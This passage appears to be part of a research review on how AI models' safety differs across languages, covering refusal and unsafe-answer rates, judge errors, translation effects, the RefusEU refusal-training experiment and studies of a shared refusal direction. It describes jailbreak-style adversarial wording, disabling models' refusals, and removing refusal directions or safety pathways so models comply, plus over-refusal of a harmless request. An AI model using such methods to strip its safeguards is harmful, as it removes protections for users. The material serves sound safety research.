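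The estimates of τ suggest that much of the variation comes from particular requests. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the fixed set were harder than in English by the team's measure, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. But language and kind of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ. The largest values were mostly for concrete harms such as theft and weapons, and values for discrimination tended to be lower. Including τ also improved predictions of which answers would be safe, from 0.89 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

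### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

Irrelevant answers lower the unsafe rate. Shen and colleagues track these answers with a following rate, but most studies report only the unsafe rate. If Grok often failed to understand Bengali or Swahili, its reversal could be due to irrelevant answers rather than safer behavior.

The team checked whether Grok had understood the requests by having another model look for signs of incomprehension in its answers. The model found them in 2.2% of answers across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, with Javanese highest at 4.0%. Excluding these answers and the requests that xAI's system had blocked raised the Javanese unsafe rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. However, an answer passed the check if it engaged with the content at all, so a fluent answer to a slightly different question could count as understanding.

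Akinode and colleagues used a broader category, sorting responses into unsafe answers, refusals and "deflections", which are neither. The figures for African languages in this table average over six languages and all of the study's harmful requests.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
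| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1% | 15.6% | 64.8% | 75.5% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

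GPT-3.5 refused 56% of harmful requests in English but only 18% in the African languages. Its unsafe-response rate shows no gap because deflections replaced the missing refusals. The averages show a smaller version of this pattern, with refusals falling by 15 points while the unsafe rate rises by 1.4.

Both newer versions of Grok were again less safe in English than in the African languages. Grok-4.3 refused equally often in English and the African languages, so its lower unsafe rate in the African languages comes entirely from deflections. Grok-4 and Gemma 3 refused more often in the African languages, which is hard to explain by poor understanding. So some models seem to be safer in the African languages, while others seem safer partly because they understand those languages poorly.

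Some deflections must be evasions rather than failures to understand, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the harmful requests in English, which it certainly understands. Harmless requests are a better test of understanding, since a model has little reason to evade them. DeepSeek 3.2 gave off-target answers to 11% of harmless requests in English, 16% in Swahili and 47% in Amharic, so poor understanding probably accounts for many of its deflections, at least in Amharic.

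Small open models can have the same problem with Swahili. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, gave Deng and colleagues' prompts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One automatic judge marked 94 of about 315 Swahili answers as invalid and another marked 71, while neither marked any in English. Shi and colleagues suspect a similar problem in Norwegian. It had one of the lowest unsafe rates in their image-and-text test, perhaps because the models were poor at following instructions in Norwegian.

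### What translation changes

A translated request may be milder or stranger than the original, or may not be harmful at all. Yet most multilingual tests rely at least partly on translation. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 sets of test questions, 27 of them about safety, and found that only eight of the 37 consist entirely of questions originally written in the language being tested.

For the item response study, native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, even though native speakers had made the translations. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations cannot be the main reason some requests are harder in some languages.

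Mistranslations do explain some of the extreme cases. The team found six severe ones among the prompts with the highest τ. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up, and another request mentioned medicine instead of illegal drugs. Only 43% of the models' answers to the Bengali car question were labeled safe, but many of the "unsafe" answers may have been responding to the milder question.

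Accurate translations can also change how threatening a request seems. Native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with unusually high τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them. Some referred to American institutions such as the FBI, and others sounded more formal or less threatening than in English.

The team had GPT-5.2 rate the wording of the 315 original English prompts, and it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing to answer it counts as a safe response, even though it is over-refusal.

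### Judges that make more mistakes in some languages

Language models usually label the answers as safe or unsafe, and their labels may be less accurate in languages they handle less well. Akinode and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with native speakers. Three speakers of each language labelled the answers that five models gave to the same 50 requests, and the team took the majority label. The last column shows how often the judge's label matched the majority label.

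| Language | Refused (people) | Unsafe (people) | Deflected (people) | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% |

The judge was least reliable where deflections were most common. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, matched human judgments only slightly more often on average (70% and 68%, up from 65%). The unsafe-response rates are also a poor guide to safety here, because the models gave fewer unsafe answers in Amharic than in Swahili but refused only 15% of the Amharic requests.

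The judge, GPT-4.1, may also have missed many unsafe answers. Across these five models and six languages, native speakers labelled 32.7% of the answers to the 50 requests unsafe, whereas GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 18.4% unsafe over the full set of requests. Akinode and colleagues call the 50 requests representative, but they may have been harder than average. Nobody labelled English answers in the same way, so it is unclear how much human labels would change the gap with English.

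The judge and human reviewers do not always disagree more in languages with less available text. In the joint test by the safety institutes, they disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on less than 5% in Swahili. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

Even a modest difference in false alarms can create a gap. Suppose, to invent another example, that a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests in two languages, and the judge catches 90% of them in both. It also wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 5% in the other language. The measured rate is then

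0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8% in English, and

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% in the other language.

A model that is equally safe in two languages can appear more than twice as dangerous in one of them if the automatic judge raises more false alarms in that language. The problem gets worse as models become safer, because false alarms then make up more of the measured rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared automatic judges with 6,442 labels checked by people, warns that an apparent increase in attack success may come from judge errors.

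Few studies check their LLM judge against human judgment in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that skip this check or report only one figure for all languages combined. *IndicSafe* (2026) has people check its judge in 12 South Asian languages, but reports one pooled agreement score of about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

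In the item response study, two human evaluators agreed with the judge 93% and 97% of the time overall. The check covered only 30 answers per language, too few to measure agreement well in any one language. Replacing the judge with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7% and one Grok configuration's from 28.8% to 32.7%. These shifts of 3 to 4 points are larger than some of the reported gaps between languages.

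Some researchers, including Yong and colleagues, translate answers into English so that they don't have to judge them in an unfamiliar language. But a translation system may turn a garbled answer into fluent English or lose the detail that makes an answer dangerous. Zhang and colleagues' human reviewers also read machine translations of the answers in low-resource languages, so they could not see any harm that the translation had removed.

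In preliminary tests for *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) found that their judge was more accurate without translation. They also had native speakers of nine of their ten languages label samples of the answers. Agreement among the speakers ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English, where 1 is perfect agreement, so even native speakers disagreed about some answers.

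### Plain and adversarial requests

Atil and colleagues also found that how languages rank on safety depends on the type of test. They tested six models in ten languages, first with plain harmful requests and then with adversarial ones, which are worded to get past safeguards. English was the safest language overall for plain requests but among the least safe for adversarial ones, while Telugu went from one of the least safe to the safest. They explain that adversarial wording works only if the model can follow it, and models follow English best.

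The plain requests also produced an exception in Anthropic's Sonnet 4, for which English was one of the least safe languages. On one set of 200 requests, the model gave unsafe answers to 6.0% in English and 1.5% in Bengali, a difference of nine answers. On the study's other test set, both rates were below 1%. Atil and colleagues left invalid answers out of the unsafe rate and acknowledge that this could obscure some results.

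These findings complicate the scale view in particular. A model whose Telugu improves may recognise more plain requests as harmful but also become easier to mislead with adversarial wording. The same improvement could therefore appear to narrow the gap in a study that used only plain requests and to widen it in one that used only adversarial requests.

### Asking once or asking ten times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and an unsafe answer the next time. Most studies ask each question once. If a model has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe answer to each of 315 prompts, it will give about 16 unsafe answers on average, but a single run could easily produce 12 or 20. Vij and colleagues repeated some tests in three languages and judged the results consistent enough, but used a single run for their analysis.

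The item response team asked each prompt ten times, so it could also measure how consistent the answers were. Models were less consistent in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in high-resource languages, with more prompts getting a safe answer on some tries and an unsafe one on others. Changing the randomness setting changed the results for many individual prompts but moved a model's overall rate by no more than about 2.5 points.

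Two languages can have the same average unsafe-response rate even if the model fails more consistently in one than in the other. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in both languages. In one, it always fails on the same tenth of requests and never on the others. In the other, every request has an independent 10% chance of an unsafe answer each time it is sent. Someone who sends each request ten times will get at least one unsafe answer to 10% of requests in the first language and to about 65% in the second (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A test that sends each request once would find about the same rate in both.

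## An experiment that varies model size and training languages together

Most comparisons of multilingual safety involve models that differ in several ways at once. Krasnodębska and colleagues came closest to testing causes directly. They trained Llama models of two sizes to refuse harmful requests and varied the languages of the training examples.

Their dataset, RefusEU, covers twelve European languages. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. "Lower-resource" fits the second group better, since all six have much more text available than a language like Hausa.

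### How the team trained and tested the models

Language models wrote harmful requests in each language, using the same 14 categories of harm and 10 writing styles. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters wrote a refusal to each request, and a version of that model with its refusals disabled wrote a compliant answer. After filtering, each language had 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests. The requests match across languages by topic but not word for word, so comparing how two training mixes perform in Latvian is more reliable than comparing Latvian with English.

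Meta's released models already refuse most harmful requests, which would hide the effect of new training. The researchers therefore started from 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models whose refusals other developers had disabled. Across the twelve languages, the smaller model gave unsafe answers to 59% of the test requests and the larger one to 68%. The researchers then used DPO with four mixes of languages to make refusals more likely than compliant answers. The table shows average rates of unsafe answers in the six lower-resource languages.

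| Model | Training examples | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's released model | – | 18.49% | 4.42% |
| Starting model, refusals disabled | – | 58.99% | 68.69% |
| Trained on English only | 2,889 | 3.29% | 9.06% |
| Trained on the six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.85% | 5.18% |
| Trained on all languages except English | 31,779 | 2.89% | 2.86% |
| Trained on all twelve languages | 34,668 | 5.98% | 0.77% |

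Two automatic judges labelled the answers, and GPT-4o mini decided when they disagreed. Meta built one of the judges, Llama Guard 3, for only eight languages, so it may have been less accurate in some of the study's twelve languages.

### The released models favour scale

Meta's released 70-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers about a quarter as often as the 8-billion-parameter model in the lower-resource languages. The largest improvements were in Latvian (34.6% to 5.6%) and Slovenian (33.7% to 7.4%). In English, the larger model was slightly worse (0.6% to 3.3%). The gap between English and the lower-resource average shrank from 17.9 points to 1.1, and 2.7 points of that reduction came from the higher English rate.

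The eight languages Meta lists as supported for Llama 3.1 include all six of RefusEU's high-resource languages and none of the lower-resource ones, so the larger model improved most in languages that Meta did not officially support. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 shows a similar pattern, with about 17% unsafe answers at 7 billion parameters and under 4% at 14 billion. But a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gave 11% unsafe answers, so differences between developers sometimes matter more than size.

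An appendix to the paper gives different rates in some languages for the same two Llama models. Those rates average 21.5% and 5.3%, so the larger model is still much safer.

### Opposite effects at the two sizes

In the 70-billion-parameter model, moving from English-only training to all twelve languages cut unsafe answers in the lower-resource languages by 8.3 points. In the 8-billion model, the same change raised them by 2.7 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other. Its size is the difference between the two changes:

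(0.77 − 9.06) − (5.98 − 3.29) = −8.29 − 2.69 = −10.98 points

If size and language coverage each had a separate effect that simply added to the other, the result would be close to zero.

Neither model size nor missing language data explains this interaction on its own. After English-only training, the larger model gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as the smaller one, but if size alone closed the gap, it should have been safer after any training mix. If the models only lacked refusals in the right languages, adding those languages should have helped at both sizes.

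Most individual languages follow the averages. When trained on all twelve languages, the larger model improved in all six lower-resource languages, most of all in Slovenian (19.8% to 1.5%) and Slovak (13.5% to 0.7%). The smaller model got worse in all six except Slovenian.

The smaller model did best when it trained on eleven languages without English, so too little capacity to learn refusals in many languages at once is a doubtful explanation here. Adding 2,889 English examples to that mix roughly doubled the model's unsafe rate, from 2.89% to 5.98%, for no obvious reason. The researchers report only one result per mix, so this jump may partly reflect chance differences between training runs. If it does, the 2.7-point rise could also be due to chance.

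The improvement at 70 billion parameters is larger and harder to dismiss, since the unsafe rate fell with each broader mix. But the Polish result is odd even at this size. The unsafe rate in Polish was 8.3% after training on every language except English, including Polish itself, and only 0.6% when English was included.

### A disagreement between the paper's text and its table

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training on all twelve languages gave the lowest unsafe rates at both model sizes, but their table shows this only for the larger model. Of the four training mixes, the all-language mix gave the smaller model its highest average unsafe rate across the twelve languages, 3.52%, and the mix without English gave the lowest, 2.13%. The all-language mix gave the smaller model its lowest rate only in the high-resource group, at 1.06%.

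Krasnodębska and colleagues published the paper in July 2026 in the findings volume of a major language-technology conference. A copy on Kusa's website has the same sentence and numbers, and NASK, the Polish research institute where two of the researchers work, repeats the claim on its project page. The table is probably right, because its averages match the rates for individual languages. On a separate test of toxic text, the smaller model also did worse in the lower-resource languages after all-language training (2.16%) than after English-only training (0.42%).

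### More languages or more examples

The all-language mix has 34,668 examples, twelve times as many as the English-only mix. The larger model might have improved just as much with that many English examples, but nobody tested this.

The high-resource mix helps partly separate the effect of language from the effect of having more data. Going from English to six high-resource languages multiplied the data by six and cut the larger model's unsafe rate in the lower-resource languages by 43%. Adding the six lower-resource languages only doubled the data, but it cut the remaining unsafe answers by 85%. If only the number of examples mattered, the first step should probably have helped more than the second, so training on refusals in the lower-resource languages does seem to matter at 70 billion parameters.

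The two model sizes may also have received different numbers of training updates. The team used twice as many processors for the larger model, with the same number of examples per processor at each step. In the usual setup, the larger model would then get half as many updates, or about 180 for the English-only mix. It still learned to refuse almost every request in English (0.05% unsafe), so short training cannot fully explain its failures in Slovenian.

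### Training on one language at a time

The researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter model separately on each language, using the same number of examples each time so that the amount of data did not differ between runs. They did this only at the smaller model size. The last column averages the rates in the eleven languages not used in training.

| Training language | Unsafe in that language | Unsafe in the other eleven |
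|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% |

Safety training in English transferred best to other languages. In seven of the other eleven languages, English examples made the model safer than the same number of examples in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the unsafe rate was 6.2% after training on English and 8.1% after training on Latvian. A developer with a similar model and a budget for 2,889 examples would have done better to write them in English, which counts against the view that each language needs its own safety data.

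The reverse did not work nearly as well. Training on Latvian left the model giving unsafe answers to 35% of requests in English.

However, the examples were not equally good in every language. A reviewer who read samples in machine translation judged the compliant answers harmful in 93% of English cases, 63% of Latvian ones and 57% of German ones. A pair teaches the model less about harm when its compliant answer is harmless. But French transferred nearly as well as English, even though only 63% of its compliant answers were judged harmful.

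### Transfer between related languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. After training on Spanish, only 1.9% of answers in Portuguese were unsafe, and after training on Portuguese, 2.1% of answers in Spanish were unsafe. After training on Czech, the figure for Polish was 3.9%.

Other related languages helped each other much less. Latvian and Lithuanian are closely related, but training on Latvian left 18.0% of Lithuanian answers unsafe, more than training on German or Polish did. French and Portuguese were among the worst training languages for Italian. On average, training on one Slavic language left 8.0% of answers unsafe in the other three, while training on a Romance language left 8.9% unsafe in the Slavic languages. The benefit of relatedness is therefore small, far below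 that of training on English or French.

How closely a model connects two languages internally may predict how well safety training transfers between them better than whether they belong to the same language family. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used DPO on English examples to make models write less toxic text. For a small multilingual model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over 17 languages. The benefit was greater in languages where the model was better at matching sentences with their English translations. That ability depends on how much text the model was trained on as well as on how similar the languages are.

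### What happened to knowledge and ordinary answers

The training hardly affected general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test available in nine of the twelve languages, nearly all scores stayed within 0.6 points of the starting models' scores.

However, the smaller model often stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only training, it answered in the user's language for only 49% of requests in the lower-resource languages, and for 23% in Slovak. After all-language training, the average was 70%. The larger model almost always answered in the user's language after either kind of training.

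This might explain much of the interaction. If English-only training taught the smaller model to reply in English regardless of the request's language, it could use the refusals it had learned in English. The larger model kept replying in Slovenian or Slovak, in which it had learned no new refusals. The single-language runs only partly fit this explanation. After training on French, the smaller model rarely replied in the user's language and was fairly safe, while after training on Italian it usually replied in the user's language and was much less safe. But after training on Lithuanian or Latvian, it mostly replied in the wrong language and was still unsafe.

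The 8-billion-parameter model's answers to harmless requests also got worse. The researchers asked the models to rephrase sentences, give opinions and write polite requests, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the lower-resource languages, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.7 as Meta released it, 1.1 after training only on English, and 1.7 after training on all the languages. After the same training, the larger model scored 3.5 and 3.3. Some columns in the paper's fluency and correctness tables are identical, which suggests a copying error, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the researchers describe the same pattern in the text.

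The 3.29% for English-only training at 8 billion parameters may therefore reflect a loss of ability as well as better refusals. RefusEU has no harmless requests designed to measure over-refusal, so the cause of the low correctness scores is unclear.

### Traces of earlier safety training

Disabling a model's refusals may not erase what it learned in safety training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that three models still tracked moral content internally after researchers disabled their refusals. It also reports that one of the three, the Llama model, still refused nearly half of the harmful requests.

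Models can also regain lost refusals from very few examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in two kinds of model, including Llama 3.1 8B, and that ten safety examples were then enough to eliminate unsafe answers. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports recovery from a single example, even after fine-tuning on harmful data. These models lost their refusals through further training, unlike RefusEU's starting models, so the comparison is indirect.

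If RefusEU's starting models kept similar traces of Meta's earlier safety training, the new examples may mostly have revived it. The results would then depend on which languages Meta had covered. Li and colleagues found that English examples can also work on models with no earlier safety training. But they measured whether models continued a text with toxic content, and a model can learn to avoid that without learning to refuse requests.

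The two starting models also differ in more than size. The paper calls both Llama 3.1, but the 8-billion model it links to descends from *Daredevil-8B* (2024), which combines several models built on the earlier Llama 3. Meta intended the 8-billion Llama 3 for use in English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). mlabonne, the developer who published the starting model, also gave it an extra round of preference training. The smaller model's language switching could come from this history, so the experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of size.

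The larger model also had the advantage of being trained on text much like its own output. Its starting version had generated the compliant answers in the training data, and Meta's released version of the same model had generated the refusals. The smaller model was trained on another model's output.

### A cleaner experiment

A better test would start from pretrained models of at least two sizes, from the same release, that have had no safety training. This is practical, since Neuwinger and colleagues trained one such version of Apertus. Developers would also need to publish how much text in each language the pretraining data contained.

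Separating the effects of training language and number of examples would require four sets of safety examples: a small and a large set in English, and a small and a large set in twelve languages. RefusEU has close equivalents of only two, the small English set and the large twelve-language set.

| Languages in the safety data | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,880 in English | 34,560 in English |
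| Twelve languages | 240 in each | 2,880 in each |

If the large English set worked as well as the large twelve-language set, the number of examples would explain RefusEU's result at 70 billion parameters. If the small twelve-language set beat the small English one, the choice of languages would matter even without extra data. Every version should receive the same number of training updates, unless the researchers vary that number on purpose.

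RefusEU cannot test the pretraining view, because the team did not vary the amount of ordinary text. A cleaner experiment would train half of the models on additional text in some of the languages before safety training. Those languages should include some with very little text, such as Hausa and Zulu, because Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety carried over poorly to these two languages in one of their models. A few languages should have no safety examples, so that the researchers could measure how well safety transfers to them.

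The safety gap in Hausa would then help separate the three views. It should narrow in the larger models if scale matters most, in models pretrained on added Hausa text if pretraining is the bottleneck, and in models trained on Hausa refusals if the main problem is missing safety data. If the refusals helped only the models pretrained on the extra text, a model would need both kinds of data.

The researchers would have to separately count refusals, unsafe answers, irrelevant answers and replies in the wrong language. They would also have to test the models on harmless requests. Native speakers should check the automatic judge in every language.

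Combining two model sizes, two amounts of text and four sets of safety examples gives 16 versions, and training each three times to measure chance variation takes 48 training runs. Hawkins and colleagues ran each of their main experiments with three random seeds and evaluated more than 350 models, but none had more than 4 billion parameters. If the larger model had 70 billion parameters, the 24 runs at that size would be expensive, so a team might begin with several smaller sizes.

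## Whether languages share one refusal mechanism

When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a small Llama model on English refusals alone, it also refused nearly all harmful requests in Portuguese and Slovak. A single refusal mechanism that harmful requests in any language can trigger would explain this. If a model has such a mechanism, English safety training strengthens refusal in every language, and as the model gets better at Yoruba, more harmful Yoruba requests will trigger it. If the model has a separate mechanism for each language, it needs Yoruba refusals in its training data.

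Behaviour alone cannot show whether languages share one refusal mechanism, because the same English training left the larger Llama model giving unsafe answers to a fifth of Slovenian requests. Several teams have therefore looked for a shared mechanism inside models.

### The refusal direction

As a model reads a request, each of its layers computes an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. Researchers record the activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

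*r* = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

If changing the activations along *r* changes how often the model refuses, researchers call *r* the refusal direction. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that three languages gave these averages:

| Language | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Direction *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |
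| Language A | (6, 2) | (7.5, 4) | (1.5, 2) |
| Language B | (2, 7) | (6, 4) | (4, −3) |

In language A, harmful requests differ from harmless ones in the same way as in English, but only half as much. In language B, they differ in an unrelated way. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for English and language A, whose directions are parallel, and 0 for English and language B, whose directions are at right angles.

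Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and wording, so the difference between their average activations may have nothing to do with refusing. A study can rule this out by changing the activations and then counting refusals, but not by comparing angles alone.

### One direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of removing and adding refusal directions in 14 languages. They machine-translated English requests into the other 13 and estimated each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. When they removed the English direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had much the same effect, so these directions help to cause refusals. Adding a direction increased refusals. With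 the English direction added, Google's Gemma 2 refused every harmful request in most of the languages, and its compliance with harmful requests in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. These rates cover only harmful requests, and adding the direction may also make a model refuse harmless ones.

The directions were also nearly parallel across languages, at least in the layers where they had the most influence on refusals.

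Even if languages share one refusal mechanism, models still refuse less outside English. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in other languages. The two kinds form distinct groups in English but lie closer together in Korean or Thai, where the harmful requests that get through tend to fall between the groups. The mechanism exists, but these requests trigger it only weakly, much like language A in the example.

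Silhouette scores measure the separation by comparing how close each request lies to its own group and to the other group. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. The table lists these scores beside the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Complied | Qwen2.5 7B: separation | Complied | Gemma 2 9B: separation | Complied |
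|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

Gemma's results fit the explanation, since its compliance rises each time the separation score falls, but Llama's and Qwen's do not. In both of those models, Yoruba has the second-best separation score of the five languages but by far the highest compliance. Llama also has its lowest separation score in German, yet it complies with only 3.5% of German requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones, which would inflate the score. That may be right, but the score would then not measure the separation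 that the explanation depends on.

Yoruba was also the exception in the main experiment. A direction taken from Yoruba had little effect on most other languages, which is why the title refers only to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably. Yoruba is the only one of the 14 languages with very little text, so the evidence for a universal direction comes almost entirely from languages in which the safety gap is already fairly small.

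### Parts of the model that several languages use

A direction summarises what thousands of neurons (the individual units in a layer) do together. Other researchers have looked for the neurons themselves.

Li and colleagues, whose English-only training made models write less toxic text in 17 languages, looked for the cause in mGPT, a small multilingual model. Using only English text, they found 36 neurons, out of about 197,000, that were active before toxic continuations and made toxic words more likely. Several of these neurons each promoted words with related meanings in many languages. Reducing the activity of all 36 lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had made the same neurons less active in every language, which explains how it could reduce toxicity in languages it didn't include.

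The benefit still varied by language, and was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four with the least text in mGPT's pretraining. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where the model was better at matching sentences with their English translations. The correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages. This is some of the better evidence that pretraining text limits how well English safety training transfers to other languages. But the result concerns toxic text, and Li and colleagues note that earlier studies had found much weaker transfer for refusals.

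Two studies from 2026 looked at refusals directly. *Who Transfers Safety?* identifies neurons that contribute to refusals in one language and checks which of them the model also uses in English. *Who Bridges Safety?* extends this to pathways, which are links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. A link counts if the two neurons tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first changes the second. The more pathways a language shared with English, the safer the model was in that language.

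Disabling the shared pathways raised Llama's average unsafe rate outside English from 31% to 53%, while disabling the same number of random pathways did not change it. In Qwen3, disabling the shared pathways raised the rate from 33% to 92%, but disabling all of a language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised it only to 83%. Disabling more safety pathways should not have a smaller effect, so the method probably doesn't isolate them as cleanly as the large effects suggest.

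In a more direct test of transfer from the same study, the researchers trained Gemma 2 on safety examples in all but one of their languages, updating only the parameters linked to the safety pathways. They then tested the model on the language they had left out.

| Language left out | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |
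| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |

All five languages improved without any examples of their own, much as Basque and Welsh did in the experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues. How much they improved is less certain, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model's rate in Bengali as 20.3% on what appears to be the same test. The study also includes no language as poorly served as Hausa or Tajik.

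### Swapping in layers from an English safety model

If languages share a refusal mechanism, it should be possible to transfer it from a model trained on English safety examples to one specialised for another language. Shin and Hwang tried this with their fine-tuned copies of Llama and Qwen. For each language, they merged the copy trained on ordinary instructions in that language with the copy trained on English safety examples, layer by layer. They measured how much each layer had changed in each copy, relative to the layer's original size and to the changes elsewhere in that copy. They kept the version of the layer that had changed more by this measure, or averaged the two if the difference was small. The merged model needed no further training.

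The table shows the rates of unsafe answers for the language copy and for the combined model.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, language copy | Llama 3.1 8B, combined | Qwen3 8B, language copy | Qwen3 8B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 57.9% | 12.8% | 44.6% | 6.4% |
| Bengali | 50.0% | 31.2% | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Telugu | 49.3% | 32.6% | 52.8% | 45.5% |
| Swahili | 58.5% | 48.8% | 73.4% | 74.3% |

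Layers trained to refuse with English examples made both models much safer in Korean. In Swahili, they helped Llama a little and Qwen not at all. The comparison with the language copies also overstates the method's benefit, because training those copies on ordinary instructions had weakened their refusals. The released Qwen averaged 41.4% over the four languages, and the combined version averaged 38.1% (lower is safer). Llama improved more over its released version, from 46.0% to 31.4%.

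For Llama, the copy trained only on English safety examples was even safer, at 24.2%. Swapping is meant to keep that safety while adding skill in the language, and the combined models did roughly as well as the language copies on general tests. The experiment suggests that these models use much of the same mechanism to refuse in Korean and English, and that Swahili and English share much less of it, at least in Qwen.

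### Languages in which the model almost never refuses

Yoruba might have been an unusual case, so Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after adding the English direction, and the same kind of separation score as above.

| Language | Complied | Complied, English direction added | Separation |
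|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | about 1% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |

Belarusian behaved like the languages in the earlier study. Its refusal direction was close to the English one, and adding the English direction nearly eliminated compliance. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction cut compliance by only about half. At the layer where the English direction worked best, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01).

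Separation explains these results better than it did the earlier ones. It falls steadily from English to Belarusian to Yoruba, and it is lowest in the two languages where the model hardly ever refuses.

Ivanova counts every answer that is not a refusal as compliance, so the 92% compliance rate for Tajik includes any confused or irrelevant answers. For Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24.7%, but a stricter count of harmful answers gave 16%. Some of the compliance that remained in Bashkir and Tajik after adding the English direction may also have been confusion.

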